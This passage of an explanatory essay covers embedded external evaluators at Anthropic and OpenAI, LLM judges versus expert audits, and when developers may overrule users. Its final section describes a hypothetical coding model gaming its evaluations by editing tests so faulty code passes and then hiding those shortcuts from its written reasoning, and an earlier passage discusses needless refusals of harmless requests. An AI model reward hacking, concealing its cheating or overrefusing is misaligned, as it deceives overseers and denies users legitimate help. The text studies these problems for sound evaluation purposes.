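Outside testers have often seen a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, since a model can do damage while the company uses it internally. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, which a tester can't see by talking to the model. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving some assessors access from inside the companies.

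Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. METR will publish its risk assessments. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto the conclusions. But Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*.

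When a report is redacted, readers must partly rely on the assessor's word. For an earlier review, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the assessors read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its risk report. They tried to mark which conclusions relied on non-public evidence, but readers who could see where information was missing still could not read it.

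OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations in November 2026: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's six-week pilot is the closest to the subject of combining measures, because it will examine whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms:

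- Transluce takes no payment and controls the text of its report.
- OpenAI must approve the staff and can ask for redactions of non-public information.
- Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the full, unredacted findings.
- Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. This right has already proved useful. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. As a result, Apollo may not be able to tell whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would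 catch them.

Critics told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the programme falls well short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. One researcher pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff also have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't pre-approved. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

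### Is expert checking too expensive?

Expert reviews cost far more than votes. Min and colleagues paid $4 per answer for claim-by-claim checking. At that rate, auditing 1,000 answers would cost $4,000 per model, and a developer would have to repeat the audit for every update. LLM judges are an obvious substitute. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that ranking answers with a language model costs about a tenth as much as using people.

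But a judge that is nearly always right can still be useless for enforcing a limit on rare failures. Suppose a judge catches 80% of dangerous answers and wrongly flags only 2% of safe ones. Model B gives 7 dangerous answers in 1,000, so the judge would flag about 6 of those and 20 safe ones. The measured failure rate would be about 2.5%, well over the limit, and most of the flagged answers would be safe.

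The same judge works much better as a filter. It would flag about 60 of the two models' 2,000 answers, and experts could read those in a day or two. They would also need to read a random sample of the unflagged answers to estimate how many failures the judge missed.

### Who may overrule users?

If visitors prefer model A, it may seem patronising for the site to give them model B. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues argue that developers who decide what a model should refuse without involving users or their representatives risk being paternalistic and imposing one culture's values on others. They add that refusing harmless requests on sensitive subjects can do harm, for example by suggesting that a minority group is not an appropriate topic of conversation.

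The same criticism applies to preference ratings. The people who rate answers for a living don't represent everyone, and they may choose what they think their mostly Western employers want. Replacing an audit with votes would therefore still let some people's values determine the answers everyone else gets.

Overruling a vote is easiest to justify when the voter lacked a relevant fact. Someone who picks the dangerous chilli recipe would almost certainly choose differently after learning about the toxin. But if someone knows the risks of rare steak and wants it anyway, the chatbot should state the risk correctly and then give the recipe. Limits should therefore cover false or missing safety information and harm to other people, while votes decide matters such as tone and length.

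The boundary isn't always clear. The clinicians, for example, objected to a blanket ban on outdated treatments. Evaluators can reduce the problem by publishing their definition of a failure and asking the people affected to help write it. Preferences also protect users from excessive caution, because visitors would vote down a chatbot that refuses every question, even though it would pass any limit on dangerous answers.

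### When models learn to pass the audit

An audit can lose its value once developers train models on what it measures. Suppose a programming model takes shortcuts on 30 of 100 tasks, such as editing a test so that faulty code passes, and mentions 20 of them in its written reasoning. The developer then trains it with a penalty for every mention. The model still takes 30 shortcuts but now mentions only five. An auditor who counts mentions would report a 75% improvement, although the model cheats as often as before and is harder to catch. Developers therefore have good reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning if auditors rely on that reasoning.

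Even without training on an audit, developers can weaken it by testing many versions of a model and releasing whichever one passes. In the cooking site's audit, a model with a true failure rate of exactly 1.5% would pass less than 2% of the time. If a developer submitted ten such versions, the chance of at least one passing would be about one in six.

Both problems are reasons to keep audit questions secret and replace them regularly. The developer should also have to disclose how many versions it tested, and the version it chooses should pass a second audit with new questions. If a model fails on 0.5% of the old questions and 3% of equally difficult new ones, the developer has probably fitted it to the old test.
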